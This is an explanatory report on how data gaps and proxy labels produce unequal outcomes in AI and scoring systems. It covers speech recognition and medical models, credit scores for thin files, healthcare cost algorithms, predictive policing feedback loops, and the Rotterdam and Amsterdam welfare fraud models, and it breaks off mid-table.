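Developers now often start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a very large general dataset, and adapt it to their task. The extra data could make up for the lack of data on small groups if most of what a model needs to learn is common to everyone.

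Absolute error rates have come down. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech models on about 43,000 recordings, including a set in which Americans of different ethnicities read the same sentences. The most accurate model on that set, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 2.8% for white speakers and 8.5% for Black speakers. The rate for Black speakers was far below the 2020 figure of 35%, although short prompted sentences are probably easier than the earlier recordings. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine models.

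Ginjala and colleagues also compared smaller and larger models from the same family. Each ratio below is the error rate of the worst-served group divided by that of the best-served group, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal error rates.

| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Ratio by ethnicity | Ratio by accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 0.6 to 1.7 billion | 3.68 to 3.03 | 2.72 to 1.82 |
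| Granite-Speech | 2 to 8 billion | 2.53 to 2.28 | 3.30 to 3.74 |
| Whisper | 0.24 to 1.5 billion | 4.04 to 3.13 | 3.23 to 5.34 |

Gaps by ethnicity narrowed in all three families. In the largest Whisper model, the difference in error rates between Black speakers (10.2%) and white speakers (9.4%) was no longer statistically clear, though the ethnic group with the lowest error rate had less than a third of the rate for Black speakers. Gaps by accent narrowed only in Qwen3. Whisper's error rate for Indian-accented speakers fell from 17.6% in the small model to 13.2% in the medium one, then rose to 19.0% in the largest. About half of the largest model's errors for these speakers were words that nobody had said. For example, it transcribed a sentence about an unpopular officer as "the 1st day of the", repeated over and over. It rarely did this with American or Canadian accents. Ginjala and colleagues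 concluded that the way a model compresses sound matters more for fairness than its size.

A model can have a low ratio because it works badly for everyone. Wav2Vec2, the oldest model in the test, had the smallest gap by ethnicity for this reason, and its error rate for Black speakers was 41.6%.

Results in medicine are similarly mixed. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of adapting one pretrained X-ray model. The most elaborate method was the most accurate for all eight findings tested, and raised the AUC for pneumonia from 0.79 to 0.86. Racial gaps narrowed for lung lesions but generally widened for pneumonia. The version whose internal numbers encoded race most weakly had the largest gaps, so making race harder to detect didn't help.

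Results for general-purpose chatbots are more encouraging, but they cover only how the models react to a patient's stated race and sex. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. There were ten significant differences in accuracy between groups with basic prompts and none with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers assigned the race and sex to otherwise identical cases, so the test did not measure whether the models can diagnose people whose disease looks unusual.

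*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) makes the longest comparison over time, testing 16 speech systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. In each dataset, it compares a standard American or British accent with the worst-served accent. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points and narrowed significantly over time in only two datasets. In one of those two, the gap returned to its average with the most recent system. Choosing the worst-served accent makes the gaps look large, and a trend across only 16 systems would have to be strong to reach significance. The systems also come from developers with different aims. Meta built one of them, MMS, to cover more than 1,000 languages, and on one dataset its error rate for speakers with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, was 65 points higher than that of the Whisper version before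 it.

Metzger and colleagues think such setbacks go unnoticed because of what developers test. They counted 61 evaluations on English speech in the technical reports for these systems. All 61 included Mainstream American English, and 12 considered a range of accents.

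## Why does a thin or noisy record lead to refusal?

A bank can train its model on many people like the applicant and still know very little about her. If her file is thin or unreliable, a sensible bank gives it less weight and relies more on how people like her usually turn out. This makes her look closer to average than she may be, and a bank that lends only to people well above average will turn her down.

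Economists developed this argument for hiring in the 1970s. They call it statistical discrimination because imperfect information leads the employer to treat groups differently, even if the employer dislikes no one.

### How noise pulls an estimate towards the average

The economist Edmund Phelps published the basic model in 1972. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set it out more fully and disputed his conclusions. An employer wants to know an applicant's true quality but sees only a signal of it, such as a test score:

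signal = quality + noise

The noise is random error, which averages zero and has nothing to do with quality. A high signal may come from a good applicant or from lucky noise, so the employer should discount it. The size of the discount depends on the signal's reliability, r, which is the share of the variation in signals that comes from real differences in quality:

r = quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance)

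The variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely values spread around their mean. To see where r comes from, imagine plotting past workers' quality against their signals and drawing the straight line that predicts quality best. The slope of that line is the covariance of quality and signal (how far the two move together) divided by the variance of the signal. Since the noise is unrelated to quality, the covariance is simply the quality variance, so the slope is r. The line also passes through the average worker. If quality and noise both follow a bell curve, no other prediction does better, and

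expected quality = r × signal + (1 − r) × group mean

Suppose groups A and B both have a mean quality of 50 with an SD of 10, but records are noisier in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| SD of the noise | 5 | 11 |
| Reliability, r | 100/(100 + 25) = 0.80 | 100/(100 + 121) = 0.45 |
| Expected quality for a signal of 65 | 0.80 × 65 + 0.20 × 50 = 62 | 0.45 × 65 + 0.55 × 50 = 57 |
| Signal needed for an expected quality of 60 | 62.5 | 72.1 |

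If a lender requires an expected quality of 60, it approves the applicant from group A and refuses the one from group B, although their signals are identical.

### Strict and lenient cutoffs

Expected quality also follows a bell curve, centred on 50 in both groups. Its SD is 10 × √r, or 8.9 for group A and 6.7 for group B, so fewer applicants in group B look either outstanding or terrible to the lender. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) describes the same effect among candidates who make equal effort, where those with noisier records look more alike to whoever is choosing.

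| Cutoff | Approved in A | Approved in B | Truly above the cutoff, in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13% | 7% | 16% |
| 40 | 87% | 93% | 84% |

Noisy records lower a group's approval rate when the lender's cutoff is above the group's mean and raise it when the cutoff is below. Under a strict cutoff, applicants have to show that they are unusually good, which is hard to do with a noisy record. Under a lenient cutoff, the lender refuses only people who look unusually bad, and a noisy record is weak evidence of that too.

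The effect on individuals is larger than the effect on these totals. A person in group A whose true quality is 65 needs a signal of 62.5 to pass the strict cutoff, and she has a 69% chance of getting one. In group B she needs 72.1, so the noise has to add at least 7.1 points, which happens only 26% of the time. The lenient cutoff has the opposite effect, passing more people in group B who should fail. Someone with a true quality of 35 should fail it, but passes 31% of the time in group A and 74% in group B.

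Aigner and Cain pointed out that without a cutoff these effects cancel. If an employer hired everyone and paid each worker according to expected quality, both groups would earn the same on average. High scorers in group B would earn less than equally high scorers in group A, and low scorers would earn more. Aigner and Cain therefore denied that Phelps's model showed discrimination against a group. Phelps had assumed that tests were more reliable for Black workers. Aigner and Cain found this implausible because the main US college admissions test predicted grades less well for Black students than for white students.

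Aigner and Cain considered two ways in which noise could still lower a group's average pay. One is that employers dislike uncertainty. In the example, the standard deviation of an applicant's true quality around the employer's estimate is 4.5 for group A and 7.4 for group B, and a cautious employer might reduce pay to allow for that uncertainty. Aigner and Cain doubted that the reduction could be large. Big firms can absorb a few bad hires, employers who mind risk less would bid up the wages of undervalued workers, and a large enough reduction would make it profitable to develop better tests.

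The other is a strict cutoff, an idea Aigner and Cain took from the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. In their extreme case, a test measures white workers' ability perfectly but provides no information about Black workers' ability, and employers hire only people they expect to be above average. Half the white workers get jobs and none of the Black workers do, although the two groups are equally able. Aigner and Cain thought a cutoff suited college admissions better than the labour market, and concluded that statistical theories probably explain little of the discrimination in pay. Lending is closer to admissions, because an applicant who misses the threshold usually gets nothing.

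The example also assumed that the groups had the same average quality. If a group's average is lower, the expected quality of its members falls too, and it falls further when their records are noisy. Lowering the average by five points would reduce an applicant's expected quality by one point with group A's reliability, but by almost three with group B's.

The result reverses if the lender ignores the difference in noise and applies the cutoff to the raw signals. Noise spreads those signals out, so 25% of group B would have a signal above 60, against 19% of group A. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) finds that selectors who disregard group membership in this way can under-represent the group with the more precise records, and Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, includes the same effect in a catalogue of selection errors. US lenders are not allowed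 to use race in their models, but a flexible model can still avoid this mistake if it takes account of how thick each file is and learns from past loans to give thin files less weight.

### When the record is missing

Having no record is the extreme case of having a noisy one. As noise grows, r falls towards zero and expected quality approaches the group mean for every applicant. In the example, everyone without a record would score 50. A lender with a cutoff of 60 would refuse them all, and one with a cutoff of 40 would accept them all.

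Developers have to decide what their software does in this situation. It can reject the applicant, refer her to a person, fill in the missing facts with estimates (imputation) or return no score.

A system can reject people by accident. If a programmer codes an empty file as zero years of history and zero missed payments, the earlier loan formula gives a 20% risk of default, which is above the bank's limit of 15%. The 20% looks like any other score, so nobody reading it can tell that the bank had no information about the applicant.

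Imputation can work if part of the record survives. Suppose the bank knows that an applicant has six years of credit history but has lost the data on her missed payments. It could fill in the average for all borrowers. If that average is half a missed payment, it adds four percentage points to her estimated risk. The total comes to 18% and the bank refuses her, although she has never missed a payment and her risk on the full record is 14%. A more careful method, k-nearest neighbours, fills the gap with data from the borrowers who most resemble her. If people with six years of history seldom miss payments, the estimate will be close to the truth.

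All these methods work only if the facts the bank has correlate somewhat with the facts it lacks. As Tucker points out, a person with no record at all has "no row in the dataset". The bank can't find her nearest neighbours, because it doesn't know whom she resembles. It could use the average default rate of past borrowers who had no record, but if it has always refused such people, it has no such rate.

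Tucker's research suggests that many companies, including some with ties to credit bureaus, return no prediction rather than try sophisticated imputation. A missing score becomes a refusal if the lender's rules require a minimum score.

Referring an applicant to a person can help because the person may obtain a second signal. The applicant from group B had a signal of 65 and an expected quality of 57. A loan officer might check her payslips and bank statements and get a second signal of 65, this time with a noise SD of only 5. The best estimate weights each piece of information, including the group mean, by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. Her expected quality would then rise to 62 and she would pass. The check takes staff time, though, so a lender may not think it worthwhile for a small loan.

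### Are US credit scores noisier for some groups?

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tested the theory on American mortgages. They combined 50 million people's credit records from the credit bureau TransUnion with property deeds, lender data and a marketing database. They used names and addresses to infer who belonged to an ethnic or racial minority, and counted the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income.

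Nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid the mortgage, a problem called selective labels. But 91% of the refused applicants had some other form of credit, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether each applicant, approved or refused, fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home equity loan in the next two years. This is an imperfect substitute, because among people who did get a mortgage, it identified only 35% of those who fell behind on the mortgage itself.

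They then measured how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had ranked the applicants by risk. Its AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805, or 7% lower, for minority applicants. It was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787, or 9% lower, for low-income applicants.

The AUC depends only on how a score ranks people within a group. If every minority applicant's score were 50 points too low, the AUC for that group would stay the same. These figures therefore show that the scores are less informative for some groups, but not whether they are also too low.

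### Is the problem in the data or the model?

Blattner and Nelson distinguished two possible causes. The first is modelling bias, where the model uses the data poorly because one rule has to serve groups with different patterns or because there are too few training cases from a group. Better modelling can fix this. The second is data bias, where the credit files are less predictive of some people's future repayments, so a new model trained on the same files would not solve the problem.

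To test for modelling bias, they built their own models from 219 facts in the credit records of 364,979 applicants. They tried building a separate model for each group, and tried giving the groups equal weight in training. The results below are for their most accurate method, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

| | AUC gap, minority and non-minority | AUC gap, low-income and higher-income |
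|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| A separate model for each group | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| One model, groups counted equally | 0.046 | 0.076 |

Neither remedy made much difference. The separate models used similar facts in similar ways, so giving each group its own model captured little that the shared model had missed. The rule here is roughly right for everyone, but some people's files contain less information about them. This differs from the earlier example, where a signal pointed the wrong way for a minority.

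What the files contain supports that reading. The credit score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as non-minority applicants to have only one or two. The score also worked less well for people who had defaulted before or had never had a mortgage. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types by these features. Differences in the mix of types accounted for 46% of the AUC gap between minority and non-minority applicants, and 53% of the gap between income groups.

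Thin files alone explain less of the racial gap than one might expect. Minority and non-minority applicants were about equally likely to have a thin file with no past default, at 14% and 15%. But 24% of minority applicants had a thin file with a serious default, compared with 11% of non-minority applicants. Many of the people the score ranks badly have files that are both thin and damaging.

The unexplained half of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. Some of them may have defaulted on payday loans, which the main credit bureaus seldom record. Blattner and Nelson added payday loan records from a specialist bureau to their models, but the gap did not narrow. Another possibility is that first defaults are harder to predict in some groups because their incomes are more volatile. A credit file does not show that one person with a spotless record is much more likely than another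 to lose her job in a recession.

In a June 2021 revision, Blattner and Nelson gave this last possibility its own category. They replaced modelling bias and data bias with approximation error, data error and irreducible error, which is what remains unpredictable even with the best use of the available facts. The main results did not change, but the new terms make it clearer what could help. New records, such as rent payments, might reduce data error. Irreducible error comes from unstable lives, and Blattner and Nelson say reducing it requires action outside the credit scoring system.

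### What would equally precise scores change?

To find out how much noise affects approvals, Blattner and Nelson modeled a mortgage lender. The lender has two signals, the credit score and all its other information about the applicant, such as debts relative to income. It combines them with the group mean, weighting each by its precision, as in the loan officer example.

To fit this model, they needed to know how risky the applicants near the approval threshold were. They estimated this using the Community Reinvestment Act, under which US examiners periodically check whether banks lend enough in poorer areas. Banks approve more loans in those areas shortly before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans and has three extra defaults, borrowers at the margin default 30% of the time. The estimated marginal default rates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for non-minority borrowers.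 If lenders had held minority applicants to a tougher standard, the minority rate would have been the lower of the two, so the estimates give no sign of such a standard, although both are imprecise.

In Blattner and Nelson's fitted model, the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others, but only about 1.2 times as large for low-income applicants as for higher-income ones. They then simulated what would happen if each disadvantaged group's scores became as precise as those of its comparison group.

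| | Minority, actual precision | Minority, equal precision | Low-income, actual precision | Low-income, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 37.4% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Gap with comparison group (points) | 17.1 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 17.0 |
| Wrongful refusals | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Wrongful approvals | 14.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

A wrongful refusal here means refusing someone the lender would have approved if it had known her true risk. For minority applicants, equal precision closes nearly half of the approval gap. This fits the theory, because their 37% approval rate means the average applicant in the group falls below the threshold, where noise makes approval less likely.

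For low-income applicants, making scores equally precise barely changes the approval gap, and wrongful refusals rise. Their scores were only slightly noisier to begin with, and better information also reveals applicants the lender would rather not have approved. The paper's abstract says that equal precision could cut approval gaps for disadvantaged groups by about half, but this is true only of the racial gap. The low-income estimates are also less certain, because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to that group.

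The simulation keeps each applicant's underlying risk the same and ignores that lenders might charge risky borrowers more instead of refusing them. In the data, Blattner and Nelson counted an application as refused if no mortgage followed within nine months, so their refusals include people who changed their minds.

They also simulated a lender that used the credit score alone. Wrongful refusals rose from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants and from 6.2% to 12.6% for low-income applicants, but by less than a percentage point for the comparison groups. People with uninformative scores therefore lose the most if a lender automates its decisions by dropping other evidence about applicants.

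Refusal can also keep a file thin. Someone who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one, so the next lender sees the same thin file. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", borrowing a term economists use for unemployment that outlasts its original cause.

### Can a better model cope with thin files?

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, dispute the claim that better modelling does little for disadvantaged borrowers. They used Experian records for a representative panel of a million US households and predicted the same outcome as ordinary credit scores, a debt at least 90 days overdue within two years. Their model combined a neural network with decision trees. They trained it on one quarter's data and tested it on data from two years later, which approximates how a lender would use it.

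Across all borrowers, their model had an AUC of 0.906, compared with 0.856 for a widely used credit score. The gains were largest for people whom the credit score ranked worst. Blattner and Nelson's machine learning models had also outperformed the existing score for every group, but had narrowed the gaps much less.

| AUC gap | Existing credit score | Machine learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Minority, mortgage applicants (2021) | 0.055 | 0.047 |
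| Low-income, mortgage applicants (2021) | 0.086 | 0.077 |
| Minority, people with credit records (2024) | 0.062 | 0.029 |
| Low-income, people with credit records (2024) | 0.132 | 0.053 |

Albanesi and Vamossy attribute the improvement to how their model handles poor data. The existing credit score was clearly less accurate for thin files than for thick ones, while their model was about equally accurate for both. Their model also gave less weight to the length of a person's credit history, which accounted for 8% of the variation in its rankings, compared with a published 15% for the credit score. This matters because 93% of people in the poorest fifth had thin files by Albanesi and Vamossy's definition, compared with 39% of everyone else.

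Both studies find that the same facts predict default in every group and that disadvantaged people more often have uninformative files. They disagree about how much a better model can extract from those files, which may be partly because they studied different people. Albanesi and Vamossy included everyone with a credit record, and about 8% of the people in their data were already 90 days behind on a debt. These people are easy to predict because they usually stay in default from one quarter to the next. Their measure of minority status is also cruder, since it counts anyone who lives in a ZIP code where most residents are Black or Hispanic. Even on their figures, nearly half of the minority gap and 40% of the low-income gap remain.

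A more accurate ranking doesn't necessarily raise a group's position in it. Under Albanesi and Vamossy's model, people in the poorest fifth moved up by about 4.5 percentiles on average, and residents of mostly minority ZIP codes moved up by one percentile. But among mortgage borrowers whose race the researchers could observe directly, Black and Hispanic people moved down by about one percentile. Albanesi and Vamossy also cite earlier work by the economist Andreas Fuster and colleagues, who found that a more flexible model of mortgage default lowered the standing of Black and white Hispanic borrowers relative to white and Asian ones.

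### How many adults have no score?

Neither study could assess a model on people with no credit record. The usual estimate of their number, 25.9 million adults in 2010, came from a 2015 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, cut that figure to 13.5 million. They estimated that 7.0 million adults had no credit record in 2020, and that about another 25 million had a record but no score.

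| Share of US adults | 2010, original | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record with a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Record without a score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| No record (credit invisible) | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

The original data had left out people whose records contained only closed accounts, deferred student loans or debts in collection. In a smaller correction in the opposite direction, Kambara and Luce stopped counting records that contained only a lender's enquiry, since an enquiry doesn't show that anyone has used credit.

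The correction halved the number of people whom the 2015 report had counted as credit invisible, but it hardly changed the number without a score, because most of the people it reclassified had a file but no score. About 18% of adults had no score in 2010, compared with 19% in the original estimate. An automated lender that requires a score would still turn all of them away. For some of the reclassified people, the only thing in the file was an unpaid debt. They need different help from people who have never used credit, because a lender who reads their file by hand will find a reason to refuse them.

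These are estimates rather than counts of people. Kambara and Luce subtracted the number of credit records from the Census Bureau's figure for the adult population, so anyone missing from the population figure is missing from the estimate too. They also discarded records that disappeared within four years, to try to remove the extra files created when a bureau split one person's records. Whether a record has a score also depends on the scoring company's rules, and they used only one commercial model.

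The correction gives no breakdown by race, age or income, although Kambara and Luce plan to publish one. The racial gaps in the 2015 report are therefore still based on uncorrected data. If Black and Hispanic adults are more likely to have a record that contains only collections, the corrected gap in credit invisibility will be smaller than the 2015 report's, and the gap in unscored records will be larger. Errors in the population figures will also matter more for a breakdown by group. The 2020 census undercounted Black Americans by 3.3%, which is more than the entire national rate of credit invisibility that year.

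## What happens when records measure contact with institutions?

A missed loan payment shows up in the lender's accounts without anyone looking for it. A drug offence enters police files only if an officer sees it or someone reports it. Similarly, a medical bill exists only if a patient got treatment, and a finding of benefit fraud exists only if an office investigated. A model that learns from such records picks up a mixture of what people did or needed and how much attention an institution paid them:

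recorded rate = true rate × share of cases that someone records

Suppose 10% of residents use illegal drugs in each of two districts. If the police record one user in five in the first district and one in 50 in the second, the recorded rates are 2% and 0.2%, and a model trained on them will treat drug use as ten times more common in the first district. Frequent contact with police or fraud investigators makes people look guiltier than others who behave the same way, while infrequent contact with doctors makes people look healthier than they are.

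### Medical bills as a measure of illness

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses specially trained nurses and extra appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals and insurers use software to help choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used commercial algorithm in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). According to Chicago Booth, the business school of one of the researchers, the software scored patients by their predicted healthcare costs, automatically identified those at or above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those between the 55th and 96th to their doctors for a decision.

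The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Among patients with very high scores, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the software automatically identified. The researchers calculated that this share would have been 46.5% without the bias.

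The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so the problem was using cost as the label. Suppose each chronic illness costs $2,000 a year to treat. A patient treated for all four of their illnesses costs $8,000, while a patient with five illnesses who is treated for only three costs $6,000. A perfect prediction of cost would rank the sicker patient lower, and an audit comparing predicted costs with actual costs would find nothing wrong.

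Obermeyer and colleagues suggested several reasons why Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients. Poorer people use medical services less even when they have insurance, partly because of the travel and time involved, and patients who distrust their doctors ask for less care. Doctors' own biases may also affect the treatment they offer.

The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias using national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a different label. They combined predicted costs with a prediction of how many active chronic conditions a patient would have, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The new label still depends partly on contact, because a condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it, so a patient who never sees a doctor could still look healthy.

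Developers may be able to spot a bad label before they build a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible labels in a sample of 1,024 patients, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. It reports that this small sample was enough to identify the least biased label. But the method can only choose among outcomes that someone has recorded.

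### Drug crime in Oakland

With police records, the worry is usually too much contact. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested how crime-prediction software would behave if it learned from drug crimes that police had recorded in Oakland, California. No complete list of the city's drug crimes exists, so they estimated how many people in each part of Oakland used illegal drugs. They did this by applying a national health survey to a synthetic population, a set of made-up residents whose demographics match the real city's.

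Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly. Recorded drug arrests in 2010 were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. (In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum later explained that the article had simplified its description of the data, which were a version of the police department's crime reports.)

Lum and Isaac fed these records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells crime forecasts to police. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate nearby for a while, as an earthquake does in models of aftershocks. The algorithm doesn't use information about race, but over 2011 it would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and towards residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar across the three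 groups.

Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports PredPol's reply that it did not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a fair objection to treating the study as an audit of PredPol's product, but it also concedes that selective enforcement can skew drug-crime data. The Markup (2021) notes that the study used no predictions that PredPol had made for a police force. It adds that PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether software or human analysts had chosen the hot spots. That result suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, who may have relied on the same skewed records.

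The Oakland estimates have weaknesses too. They rely on a national survey, which cannot capture everything particular to one city. The survey also measured only drug use, while police arrest people for selling drugs as well. Selling may well be more concentrated than use, but it would have to be extremely concentrated to explain a 200-fold gap.

### How patrols produce their own evidence

Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if police found 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and those extra crimes went into the next day's data. The software then predicted an ever larger gap in crime between the places it had targeted and the rest of the city.

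Suppose two districts, A and B, have equal crime, but A starts with 11 recorded incidents and B with 10. Every day the police patrol the district with the higher count and record one incident there.

| After | District A | District B | A's share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| 10 days | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| 100 days | 111 | 10 | 92% |

Every entry in the record is true, but the police never learn that B has as much crime as A because they never go to B. If B had started with the extra incident, the final counts would have been reversed.

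The loop breaks if the police stop using the totals to decide where to patrol. If patrols alternate between the districts, the counts after 100 days are 61 and 60. The police could also compare incidents per patrol instead of total incidents, but they would still need to patrol B now and then to have a rate for it.

Real police forces seldom send every patrol to one place. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a less extreme rule, in which the chance of patrolling a district equals its share of recorded incidents. They represented two districts by red and black balls in an urn. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

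When crime is equal in the two districts, the mix of colours in the urn eventually settles at a fixed proportion that depends on chance and the starting counts. If the urn starts with 11 red balls and 10 black ones, the first district's share of patrols usually ends up between about 30% and 75%. When crime differs at all, the share of patrols going to the district with more crime tends towards 100%. This happens even if a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in the first district and an 11% chance in the second.

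That proof applies to the very long run. By a rough calculation, if those two districts started with equal counts, the busier district's record would have to grow about 30-billion-fold before the quieter one's share of patrols fell to 10%. Patrols shift much faster when the difference in crime is bigger and the system discards old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland regions using Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the busier region's share of patrols rose to 100%, though it had 57% of the crime.

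Reports from residents help because they arrive whether or not police are patrolling. If the model weights reports and police discoveries equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier region 60% of patrols, close to the correct 57%. But this result assumes that people report crime at the same rate everywhere. When Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol's algorithm for a simulated year, its allocations varied wildly from one run to the next, and it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports from residents.

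The proposed remedy is to discard some of the incidents that patrols discover, and a larger share where police patrol more. Suppose police make 90 patrols in one district and 10 in another, and find one crime each time. The remedy would drop 90% of the incidents from the first district and 10% from the second, leaving nine from each. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. With this correction, both the urn and PredPol's algorithm settled around the right shares.

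Counting incidents per patrol makes two districts' records comparable only if a patrol is equally likely to notice a given crime in either district. It won't make them comparable if officers stop and search people in one district but drive through the other. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that this correction might fail in that case.

### Outcomes known only for the people investigated

A welfare office that trains a model on past fraud investigations faces the selective labels problem, because it doesn't know whether the people it didn't investigate had broken any rules. Child welfare agencies that train models on past investigations face the same problem.

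The way a benefits office chose which cases to investigate can create a pattern in its records that doesn't exist among recipients as a whole. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, describes how this could happen with anonymous tips. As an invented example, suppose 21% of women and 21% of men on benefits have broken a rule. The office investigates 100 women because of tips and 100 men picked at random, and finds that 50 of the women and 21 of the men broke a rule. A model trained on those records will rate women as more than twice as risky as men.

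Testing the model on more cases of the same kind won't expose the mistake. In those cases, 35.5% of people broke a rule, compared with 50% of the women the model flags, so the model looks about 40% better than picking people at random. Among all recipients it would be no better than chance, because women and men break the rules equally often.

Tests on investigated cases also leave out most false negatives. If half of an office's investigations find a violation, the office still doesn't know how many rule-breakers it never investigated. To find out, it has to check some people at random, including people the model rates as low risk.

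Rotterdam did run random checks, which give an idea of how misleading its other data were. About 21% of randomly selected recipients had broken a rule, compared with around 50% of the people in the training data. The city had trained its model on a mixture of random checks, tips, cases picked by earlier versions of the model, and "theme" investigations, which might cover all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood, for example. People under 27 made up about 7% of recipients, so a representative training set of the same size would have contained about 880 of them, but the city's contained only 52. Age was nevertheless the input that most affected people's scores, and younger people scored as riskier.

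### Rotterdam's fraud scores

Rotterdam used its model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Some only had to send in documents, while inspectors visited others at home. People could lose their benefits or owe large repayments because of small errors. The label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud.

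The model used 315 inputs, among them age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' opinions, including comments on a person's appearance. Dozens of inputs described appointments and other dealings with the welfare office, so a person's score depended partly on how the office had treated them.

The city gave Lighthouse Reports the model and its code but refused to release the training data, then accidentally released much of it inside a file of charts. Lighthouse used the data for two kinds of test. One compared how often the model flagged real groups, such as parents and non-parents. The other compared the scores for two copies of everyone's data that differed in a single trait. Parents were over-represented among high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7. When Lighthouse changed the data to give everyone one child and left the rest alone, the factor was 1.09. Most of the difference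 therefore came from things that tend to go along with parenthood, such as a past relationship.

Language alone had a larger effect. When Lighthouse changed everyone's data to show poor Dutch, people were 2.2 times as likely to get a high score as when the data showed good Dutch. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high score, and people in financial difficulty were more than twice as likely as people without such problems. Giving everyone the traits of a migrant mother produced more than five times as many high scores as giving everyone the traits of a single Dutch man.

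These tests show whom the model flagged, but not whether it was wrong about them. Lighthouse had no access to the outcomes of the investigations, so it couldn't compare error rates between groups. Some groups may have broken the rules more often. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. Among all recipients, 21% had broken a rule. If the 50% improvement applied to all recipients, about 32% of flagged people would have broken a rule, and the other 68% would have been investigated despite having broken none.

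Rotterdam accepted the findings. It said that its own tests had produced similar results, that it had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021, and that language was an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. The model's code included a test for over-represented groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019, the year the Dutch learned that their national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city tried to do better by consulting outside experts, testing for bias and choosing a type of model whose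 reasoning staff could inspect. A council of welfare recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop age and some other inputs, but still opposed the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Smart Check scored new welfare applications and flagged those above a threshold for investigation. It used 15 inputs, including a person's assets, past benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out nationality, gender and postcode. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, an enforcement officer would check each flag before anyone investigated, and a different employee would make the final decision.

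The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Each case was labelled according to whether staff had considered it "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports analysed the model and found that more than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

The city chose to define a fair model as one that wrongly flagged the same share of each group, so that no group would bear more than its share of pointless investigations. Lighthouse's figures for the first version of the model show how much this choice matters.

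| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
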